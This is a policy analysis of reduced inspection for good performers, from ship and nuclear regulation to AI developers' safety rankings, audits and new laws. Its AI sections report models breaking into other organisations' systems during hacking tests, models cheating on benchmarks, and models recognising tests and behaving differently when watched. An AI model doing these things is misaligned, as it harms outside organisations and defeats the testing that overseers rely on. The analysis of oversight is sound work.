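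The US Coast Guard's QUALSHIP 21 programme, which began in 2001, gives well-run foreign ships a certificate and less frequent examinations. To qualify, a ship needs a good record of its own and a flag state, the country where it is registered, that also qualifies. The Coast Guard detains ships that are too unsafe to sail, and a flag state qualifies only if the Coast Guard detained no more than 1 percent of its ships examined over three years. A ship detained for its own failings is removed from the programme, and every certificate expires after a fixed term.

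Making a ship's eligibility depend on its flag state's record gives that state's government a reason to supervise all its ships. But detentions are rare, so luck has a large influence on which countries stay eligible. If the Coast Guard examines 100 of a country's ships in three years and each has a 1 percent chance of detention, the country has a 26 percent chance of losing its eligibility by having two or more detentions. A country whose ships are twice as dangerous, each with a 2 percent chance of detention, has a 40 percent chance of staying eligible. The detention limit is more reliable for countries with thousands of examinations.

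No published study seems to compare members of either scheme with similar operators outside it, before and after the members joined. An expiry date at least forces the regulator to look again before it renews the status. The long exemption for England's outstanding schools did not. CMS similarly monitors nursing homes for three years after they leave its list of poor performers.

### Grades that stay private

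The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, evaluate each plant about every two years and grade it from 1, the best, to 5. Chief executives hear how their plants compare at private meetings, where a poor grade embarrasses them in front of people whose opinions they value. The industry's insurer also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

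Executives share an interest in taking the grades seriously, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Confidentiality may help evaluators to be frank and staff to admit mistakes they would hide from a journalist. It also prevents a plant from advertising a top grade, so its managers have less reason to protect a public image. But they still hear the praise, and INSAG's account of over-confidence doesn't depend on the praise being public.

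The drawback of this frankness is that the public doesn't see the results, so people who live near a plant can't find out whether the industry thinks it is badly run. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the NRC could withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Outside researchers can't check how well the grades predict trouble, or whether plants decline after receiving a grade of 1. American plants have become safer since 1979, but the NRC regulated them throughout, so the improvement doesn't show how much INPO contributed.

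This matters more now that the NRC is inspecting less. Marzano thinks the cuts mean relying more on plants to find their own faults, and at his suggestion the Commission told its staff to review the agency's agreement with INPO after the 2028 assessment. Crowell regards INPO's work as a complement to independent inspection, not a replacement. A private grade is a useful second opinion when the regulator also makes its own visits, but if the regulator has largely stopped inspecting, the public has no independent way to know whether the grade is right.

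### When good performers should get fewer visits

Regulators have good reason to inspect good performers less often. In California, inspections prevented 9 percent of injuries on average. If an inspection had that effect at every site, it would prevent about one injury a year at a site with 12 injuries a year, and about one every four years at a site with three. Moving an inspection from the second site to the first would therefore prevent four times as many injuries.

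OSHA has tried to keep good performers alert by aiming inspections at workplaces with roughly two to four times the average injury rate. It chose some of these workplaces at random, and Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a study of the results. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, and that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many by choosing workplaces better.

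The prospect of fewer visits can also motivate poor performers to improve, as in Harrington's model, although fewer visits give sites that already have the status more room to relax. Both arguments assume that the regulator still knows which sites are good when it rarely visits them, but Ofsted apparently did not. A refinery's low injury rate may justify fewer inspections of ladders and hard hats, but not of relief valves.

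A small random sample would recover much of the lost information cheaply. Suppose a regulator has 200 recognised sites and would normally visit each of them every four years, or 50 a year. It could instead visit 20 a year at random and send the other 30 inspections to more dangerous places. If a fifth of the recognised sites had developed serious faults, and inspectors recognised the faults when they saw them, the chance of missing them all would be

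0.8^20 ≈ 0.012

or about 1 percent. If only one site in 20 had slipped, the chance would be 36 percent, so the sample would detect widespread decline much sooner than isolated cases. Every site would also face a 10 percent chance of a visit each year, and the regulator could raise that chance as soon as the sample gave it reason to worry.

OSHA could make unannounced inspections at a random sample of its Star sites. Inspecting 5 percent of the 1,163 sites in its 2019 evaluation each year would take about 58 visits. If OSHA also inspected some ordinary workplaces in the same industries at random, researchers could compare the two groups.

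## Have AI developers praised for safety become less careful?

The nearest thing the AI industry has to a safety prize is first place in a ranking, most recently the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. First place does not bring good-performer status, because no regulator inspects an AI developer less often for having a good safety record. Lighter inspection therefore could not explain any loss of care that followed.

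The praise is faint, though. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come first in all four editions but has never scored better than a C+. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, wrote that companies would not want to show off the third edition. In July 2026 the institute said that even the strongest performers were far from adequate. A manager at Anthropic who accepted that assessment would conclude only that her company had done less badly than its rivals.

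A reputation for safety can still be worth having. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practice.

### How the institute grades companies

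For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff chose nine companies, mainly for the capability of their models, and collected evidence on 37 indicators. The indicators include whether outsiders test a model before its release and how well the company protects whistleblowers. The evidence, collected until 3 June, came from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey.

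Seven outside experts then graded each company in the domains they knew best. The six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Existential safety covers preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

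The experts decided for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute converted their letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. It used much the same method in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The overall grades were:

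| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
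| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

In early December 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition as its latest, so no grades yet cover the second half of the year.

The early improvement is hard to interpret because the institute rebuilt the index after the first edition. That edition had 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and the second had 33. The last two editions are more alike because the institute kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. Two of the eight experts left the panel and one joined.

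Even between these two editions, small changes mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, which took it just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the margin of error. But suppose that five experts grade each domain and that their grades typically differ from the average by 0.7, the distance from a C to a B-. The standard error of a company's overall score would then be

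0.7 / √(5 × 6) ≈ 0.13

and a change between two editions would have to exceed about 0.35 to stand out from chance. Only xAI and DeepSeek changed by more than that. The true margin could be wider, because a strict expert is probably strict in every domain, or narrower, because most of the experts graded both editions.

Grades also depend on what a company chooses to disclose, and answering the institute's survey is one of the indicators. Meta skipped the survey for the previous edition but answered it for the 2026 edition, and its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+. xAI answered the previous survey but skipped the 2026 one, and its grade fell from C to D. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims or always tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture.

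A panel with different views might have ranked the companies differently. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several members are prominent advocates who worry about advanced AI, and that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It said that its customers add their own safety controls and that outsiders can examine the models. The panel has been fairly stable, however, so its views matter less for changes over time.

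### The pledges to pause

Critics most often cite a change in the companies' promises as evidence of decline. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safety and security measures that each level required. If a model's capabilities outpaced those measures, Anthropic was to stop training more powerful models until the measures caught up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original clause, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

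Anthropic (2026) dropped this commitment in the third version of the policy, on 24 February, twelve weeks after the company came first in the index for the third time. The institute's reviewers say that under the new version the company will consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new policy allows more flexible responses than the old one, which had a single trigger.

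Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Neither reason is complacency, since a complacent company would say that it had no need to pause because its models were safe. The reasons also don't describe an incentive effect, since they concern the disadvantage of keeping the promise rather than the risk of punishment. But companies can give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, and only internal records would show what the board believed about the company's safety.

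*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence from inside Anthropic, argues that the company was always free to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On this view, the company used an exception it had openly stated. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers outside the company believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's promises. The defence may be right about the wording, but the pledge was always weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could drop it when rivals raced ahead, which is when a pause would hurt the company most.

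The institute's reviewers said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments made in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". If other companies copied Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, recognition may have done harm by spreading a weaker standard, even if it made nobody complacent.

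The next table compares the eight companies in both of the last two editions, in order of their rank in December 2025.

| Company | Change in score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Weakened a pause pledge, according to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.01 | B to C+ | C+ to B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | B to C+ | C+ both times | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | C+ both times | C+ to C | Yes |
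| xAI | −0.52 | D to D- | D+ to D | Not reported |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | D+ to F | D- both times | No published framework |
| Meta | +0.22 | D to D+ | D+ to C- | Yes |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | D to F | F both times | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.11 | D to F | F to D- | No published framework |

All of the top three retreated, but this is weak evidence of an effect of praise, because only five of the eight companies had a published framework to weaken. Four of those five retreated. If the four were chosen at random, the chance that they would include the whole top three is 2 in 5. It would be 5 in 70, or about 7 percent, if all eight companies had had frameworks. Companies that make more commitments have more to withdraw, as was the case in EPA's Performance Track.

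Meta doesn't fit the complacency explanation well. It ranked sixth of eight in December 2025 and had received an F a year earlier, so it had little praise to make it complacent, yet reviewers said that it retreated too. xAI, which had never scored above a D, fell to an F in July 2026, when the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The top three companies lost an average of 0.04 points between the editions, while the other five lost an average of 0.24. If praise had made the leaders careless, and the index could measure carelessness, their scores should have fallen more than the others' did.

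The index probably cannot measure whether developers become less careful after praise. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose after the company dropped its best-known promise, and Meta's grade also rose. The reviewers liked the detail in Anthropic's new framework and its provision for outside checks, and may have thought these outweighed the loss of the promise. A published framework also describes only what a company says it will do when it finds a danger, and vigilance depends on how hard the company looks for dangers.

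The episode suggests a weakness in the index as an incentive. Anthropic lost 0.01 points and stayed in first place. The other leading companies had also retreated from their commitments, so the order at the top did not change. A company that cares about its rank has little reason to keep a burdensome promise if its closest competitors are dropping theirs.

### Were the leaders checking less?

Risk assessment comes closest of the six domains to measuring vigilance. The institute grades it on the tests companies have run on their current models, not on their promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ between the last two editions, the clearest sign in the index that praised companies may have become less careful. However, four of the five lower-ranked companies also fell, three of them to an F. Stricter grading could explain these declines, since models had become much more capable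 and the experts on the panel may have expected more thorough tests. The institute also gave them a summary of new state laws with the evidence, which may have raised their expectations further.

Anthropic, the top-ranked company, seems to have let its uplift trials lapse. These trials measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for conducting the only human trials of biological risk. A year later the institute found that no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship models it examined, and one reviewer called this "a big threat vector". Anthropic may have thought that its earlier trials had answered the question, or it may have had no time for new ones between releases. If it skipped them because it assumed the results would be reassuring, that would be complacency, but the index gives no reason for the change.

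The reviewers also found that companies had paid little attention to the risks of using new models internally before release. OpenAI was the only company to say how its outside tests related to internal use, and it said that some of them finished only after its own staff had used the models widely. This disclosure made it look worse than companies that disclosed nothing. The institute gives no comparable information for earlier years, so nobody can tell whether companies had become less attentive to these risks.

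### The incidents of 2026

From July 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases:

| Announced | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude had broken into three organisations |
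| 5 August | Meta | Its Muse model had broken into another company |
| 18 September | Google | Gemini had broken into three companies in May |

Most of these accidents happened while companies were testing their models' ability to attack computers. Meta said a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, the security firm running its test, gave the model access to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's breaches also happened in misconfigured tests. According to KTVU's summary, OpenAI and Google explain how the models got in, for instance with stolen credentials or guessed passwords, but say less about why nobody stopped them.

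A misconfigured test could result from complacency, if engineers assumed that the model was sealed off and did not check. But it could also result from haste, or from confusion over whether the developer or its contractor was responsible for checking. There is also no record of how carefully the same companies isolated their tests in 2024, when they had received less praise or none.

Both the best- and worst-ranked of the four companies had such accidents. All four have very capable models and test them for dangerous abilities, and a developer that ran no hacking tests would have had no accidents of this kind. A careless test that did no harm with an older model could lead to a break-in with a more capable one, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which the institute says found thousands of previously unknown software flaws without human guidance. Incidents would therefore rise as models became more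 capable, even if precautions stayed the same.

Reported incidents also depend on how hard a company looks for them. Anthropic found its three after reviewing 141,000 test runs. If each break-in happened in a single run, the rate was one in 47,000. A company with the same rate that reviewed only 10,000 runs would have about a 19 percent chance of finding any (1 − e^(−10,000/47,000) ≈ 0.19), so it would probably report none and look safer.

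How the incidents came to light is better evidence of vigilance than how many there were. Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm after detecting the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI's announcement. Google disclosed its incidents about four months after they happened, and only when the Wall Street Journal asked. Anthropic's disclosure followed its own review. These differences do not match the ranking especially well, since OpenAI was second and Google DeepMind third, and neither case suggests close monitoring. But slow detection may mean that their monitoring had never been good enough, which was also the better explanation for the faults at Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon.

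The July grades do not reflect any of this, because the institute stopped collecting evidence in early June. If the institute marks these companies down in the next edition, their scores will appear to fall soon after a good result. Part of the fall would come from the new indicator on safety incidents, and part from incidents that a less thorough company would never have found.

### What the companies did afterwards

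Some of the companies' conduct since July is evidence against complacency. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. The same month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside assessment, though the Center for AI Safety wrote in *AISN #83* that it went little further than the companies had already promised.

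On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model from November to January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on the next. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

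Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That figure is ambiguous in the same way as a plant's count of near-miss reports. The problems had gone unnoticed until someone looked, but Amodei says AI tools are finding similar numbers across the industry, so the total may mostly reflect a better search.

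According to Amodei, no incident had prompted the delay. If so, Anthropic slowed down without a specific alarm, as advocates of chronic unease recommend. But he made the decision after months of break-ins and public criticism, so the company had plenty of other reasons for alarm. Drug makers in the study described earlier also turned towards safety after a serious error, then drifted back over the following years. The delay is too recent to show whether Anthropic will do the same.

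The delay may also have raised Anthropic's share price. The shares had begun trading on 19 November and rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, though investors may have had other reasons to buy that morning. If investors do reward caution, a company might slow down to protect its reputation, whatever it believes about its models. Scripps News reports that Amodei described the delays in launching models as costly, and that the company is under pressure to meet Wall Street's expectations. Whether concern about the models or about reputation was the stronger motive may not matter much for public safety, as long as both last.

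In February Anthropic argued that unilateral commitments made little sense, and in November it delayed training on its own. The two are consistent if the company objects to binding itself in advance but is willing to stop when it sees fit. While it lasts, a discretionary delay can be just as useful as one the company had committed to. But outsiders can't predict whether Anthropic will delay again, or say it has broken a rule if it doesn't.

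### Critics and defenders of the safety culture

Several prominent safety researchers have left Anthropic in recent months, and Nolan reports that some accuse it of pushing the industry towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned over safety, spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

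Most of these critics accuse the company of taking a risk it understands, rather than of complacency. The Future of Life Institute quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, as saying that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". David Krueger, another panel member, calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" but also says that they "are starting to get anxious". If he is right, they are going ahead despite their anxiety, and a remedy would have to change what they gain by slowing down.

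Amodei argues that a careful company at the front of the field can raise standards at the others, and says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its principles. He concedes many mistakes but writes that "our track record validates the overall strategy". That sounds a little like over-confidence, the first of INSAG's stages of decline at nuclear plants. But in the same essay he calls this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and argues for slowing down. Moral licensing is also possible, because a company known for caution might feel entitled to a lapse, but public statements cannot establish either problem.

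Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says that companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", but he thinks the index is doing some good. He told Axios that it was already affecting internal discussions and that more companies now answer the survey, which "shows that they care". A company that had stopped worrying about its safety would have little reason to fill in a long questionnaire about it, unless it wanted a better grade.

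The ranking has varied too little to show whether praise makes developers less careful. Anthropic has ranked first in every edition, so researchers cannot compare its conduct with a period since the index began when it ranked lower. A new edition appears every five to seven months, so Anthropic's decisions always come soon after praise. The index leaves out smaller developers, which might otherwise serve as a comparison group. Researchers would learn more from internal records, such as how many test runs staff reviewed in the months before and after each edition.

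Testing the models repeatedly would at least reduce the dependence on company documents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker covering 17 benchmarks that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7.

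Google DeepMind's results varied by test and model. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. An award based on only one of these tests could mislead people about performance on the other, as awards for low injury rates misled people about the risk of blowouts.

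## How would good-performer status for AI developers work?

AI developers in the United States face so little compulsory inspection that regulators have almost nothing to excuse them from. The European Union already treats developers who signed a document more lightly than those who didn't, regardless of their safety records. Several newer American laws and agreements create audits that could one day support a real good-performer status.

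### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that make general-purpose models such as Claude or Gemini. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet them, including the extra safety duties for the most capable models. Under the Act, developers can rely on following the Code to show that they comply, until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard covering these duties.

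Signing the Code also changes how the European Commission supervises a developer. In its guidelines on the Act, the Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Other developers must show in their own way that they comply with the Act, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission also considers a developer's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

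This resembles good-performer status, but a developer can sign without having performed well. OSHA checks a site's injury record and visits the site before giving it Star status. The Act doesn't specify how many broken commitments would end the lighter treatment, or how a developer could regain it. The Commission can still demand documents from signatories, test their models and fine them, so it could in effect withdraw the benefit from a signatory by supervising it more closely.

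### California gives the status to auditors

California considered giving developers a more valuable status. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises an early version of a bill under which certification might have protected developers from liability in lawsuits over certified models. The California State Assembly analysed a later draft that provided for assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final law contains neither the liability protection nor the assessments.

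The law that the governor signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a status to auditors rather than AI developers. By January 2028, a state agency must set out how auditors with proven expertise in AI risk can become "independent verification organizations". It must also write procedures for suspending or ending the designation that cover conflicts of interest, misleading statements and poor cybersecurity, among other failings. The law doesn't specify whether an auditor that loses the designation can apply again.

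Developers do not have to hire one of these auditors, and the law states that California is not endorsing any model. A developer gains only a possible advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Because this applies whatever the audit found, a developer could cite an audit that found problems, though the person suing could cite the same problems.

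Another law from the same month, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits it covers. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. The register could matter a good deal for any later scheme, because a lenient auditor can give a careless developer a clean record.

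### Illinois requires an audit but rewards nobody

Illinois goes further than California by requiring developers to undergo an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. From 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that no other state requires such an audit.

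The law requires an audit but gives developers no benefit for a good report. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirement to publish and follow a safety framework, which the developer writes itself. The auditor also assesses internal controls, but doesn't have to decide whether the models are safe or check compliance with the separate duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

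A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, so it has a reason to write one that is easy to comply with. Even for the smallest company the law covers, the first fine could not exceed 0.2 percent of yearly revenue. The higher fine for repeat violations works a little like the bad group in Harrington's model, but a bad audit doesn't lead to more frequent audits, and the law has no rule on whether an old violation ever stops counting.

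The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, and the law doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict one.

Illinois will treat a developer as compliant if it meets the requirements of a federal regime that the state has designated as equivalent. This convenience is open to every developer and doesn't mean lighter inspection, because the federal regime must require similar audits and incident reports.

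### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its clauses. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour and to have an internal team check the monitoring. An outside auditor then assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

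The quoted clauses mention no reward for a good report or penalty for a bad one. They don't require companies to publish the reports or to report incidents to a government, so the Accord would probably not qualify as an equivalent federal regime in Illinois. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both receive clean reports after audits of very different quality.

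The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They aim to have the board committees review compliance by the end of January 2027 and have committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the same date.

The table compares the terms of each scheme.

| Scheme | Who decides | Benefit | How long it lasts | Loss and return |
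|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, by signing | Easier proof of compliance and more predictable supervision | Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard | The Act doesn't say |
| California SB 813 | State agency, which designates auditors | An audit that developers can cite in court | No term for the auditor's designation | Agency will write rules for loss; the law is silent on return |
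| California AB 1405 | State agency, which registers auditors | Right to sell audits | Auditors pay a yearly fee | Removal for violations |
| Illinois audits | Auditor hired by the developer | None | Until the next yearly audit | No status to lose, but violations bring fines |
| White House Accord | Auditor hired by the company | None mentioned | No term mentioned | None mentioned |

A separate executive order from June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to a model before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). If such access became compulsory, a regulator could require 30 days instead of 90 from developers with good-performer status.

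### Evaluators inside the company and tests from outside

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to the company. These evaluators resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. They could watch how staff respond to an alarm in an ordinary week instead of reading about it in a yearly report. But resident inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a plant can't send them away. An embedded evaluator whose access depends on a company's promise has less protection if she reports something embarrassing.

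An embedded evaluator's value also depends on what she may see and repeat. The Illinois law gives yearly auditors access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but lets developers restrict note-taking and copying to protect secrets. If an evaluator worked under the same restrictions, she might struggle to prove later that managers had ignored her warning. A regulator would probably want embedded evaluators to be able to contact it without the company's permission before it relied on them to grant good-performer status.

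Access can also make an evaluator too comfortable. Even the NRC's inspectors at Davis-Besse missed the warning signs, and someone who spends years among friendly, capable engineers may come to share their assumptions. Rotating evaluators between companies would therefore make sense.

Public testing avoids much of this dependence. Outsiders can usually repeat tests such as those in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker whenever a new model comes out. However, they can't test a model that a developer is still using only internally, or see whether the developer's staff read the alarms. Gray Swan also sells AI security products and testing, so a developer it ranks might be a customer. A regulator that wanted to use the results to decide who gets good-performer status would need to know who had paid for them.

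### How AI developers differ from refineries and reactors

A refinery inspector who returns after three years finds mostly the same pipes, but an AI developer may replace its main product several times in a single year. If an auditor examines a developer's newest model in January and the developer releases a new one every three months, the newest model in December will be three releases past the audited one. The Illinois law requires a new risk summary with each model but an audit only once a year.

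A company's habits in isolating tests, protecting model weights and investigating alarms carry over from one release to the next, much as a plant's maintenance culture outlasts a particular valve, so evidence about them stays relevant after a model is replaced. A sensible status would therefore assess the company separately from each model, and the model assessments would expire sooner.

A model can also be dangerous before release, since a developer's own staff may use it for months before customers do. Illinois requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of the risk from this internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. A status that depended only on tests at release would not cover those months.

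Some AI models can tell when they are being tested, so they may behave well during a test and differently in ordinary use. A refinery given a week's notice of an inspection can tidy its walkways but can't replace miles of corroded pipe, whereas a model that recognises a test may need no preparation to behave well.

A small calculation shows how much this weakens a good result. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A test would expose the tendency 80 percent of the time if the model did not recognise it as a test, and a safe model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

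(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test three times in four and then behaves well. The test exposes it only 20 percent of the time, and after a pass the chance that it is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08

An evaluator learns very little from a test that the model recognises as a test, and repeating it won't help much if the model recognises it every time. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or examine random samples of the model's real work, where it has less reason to behave as if it were being tested.

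Thresholds are also harder to set for AI developers. OSHA can compare a site's injuries with its industry's average, and the NRC has decades of records from similar reactors. AI has had no disaster on the scale that these laws aim to prevent, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. If each new model carried a 14 percent risk of disaster, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of 20 releases without one. Models also change so much that the first few releases may be a poor guide to the twentieth.

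Illinois will collect some of the missing data, but probably not enough. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or very large losses. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Many of the 2026 break-ins would probably not have qualified. From 2029 the state will publish anonymized yearly figures, so researchers won't be able to check whether developers with good audits later had more incidents.

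### An illustration: one year of releases

This scheme is hypothetical, and its numbers are only illustrative. A regulator tests each new model for 90 days before release, or for 30 days if the developer has good-performer status. To earn the status, a developer must have a clean audit of its working practices, and its latest model must have passed the full 90-day test. The status lasts 12 months, during which the regulator makes some random visits to read records of how the developer uses its models internally.

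The status lapses early if the developer hides an incident, reports one late, or misses one that competent monitoring would have caught. A large jump in capability doesn't end the status, but the new model has to go through the full 90 days.

| Month | What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| January | The developer has a clean audit, and Model A has passed the full test | Status begins |
| April | Model B is ready, slightly more capable than A | 30-day test |
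| June | Staff find that Model B escaped from a test environment, and report it within 72 hours | Status continues while the regulator checks the repair |
| July | Model C is ready, and is far better than B at hacking | 90-day test, but status continues |
| October | Model C goes on sale, and another company finds that it broke into its systems two weeks earlier | Status lapses because the developer's monitoring missed the break-in |
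| November | Model D is ready | 90-day test |

The regulator treats June and October differently because it wants developers to look for incidents. Suppose losing the status would delay a developer's next two models by 60 days each, or 120 days in total, and outsiders would discover only a quarter of the incidents it hid. If the regulator withdrew the status after every reported incident, a developer would expect a delay of 120 days from reporting an incident but only 30 days on average from hiding it, so it would have a reason to hide incidents.

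Withdrawing the status in October slows down Model D but does not affect Model C, which is already on sale. The regulator would need a separate power to restrict Model C. Even that power would be of limited use if the developer had published Model C's weights, because other people would have copies.

To regain the status, the developer should have to show that it has repaired its monitoring. Three months without a serious incident would be a poor test, because a developer whose carelessness led to one such incident a year on average would still pass about 78 percent of the time (e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78).

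The regulator could instead stage 20 harmless break-ins at random times and require the developer's monitoring to catch at least 18. A developer that catches 95 percent of such break-ins would pass 92 percent of the time. One that catches 80 percent would pass 21 percent of the time, and one that catches 60 percent would almost never pass. Embedded evaluators could run the exercise without warning the staff who watch the alarms.

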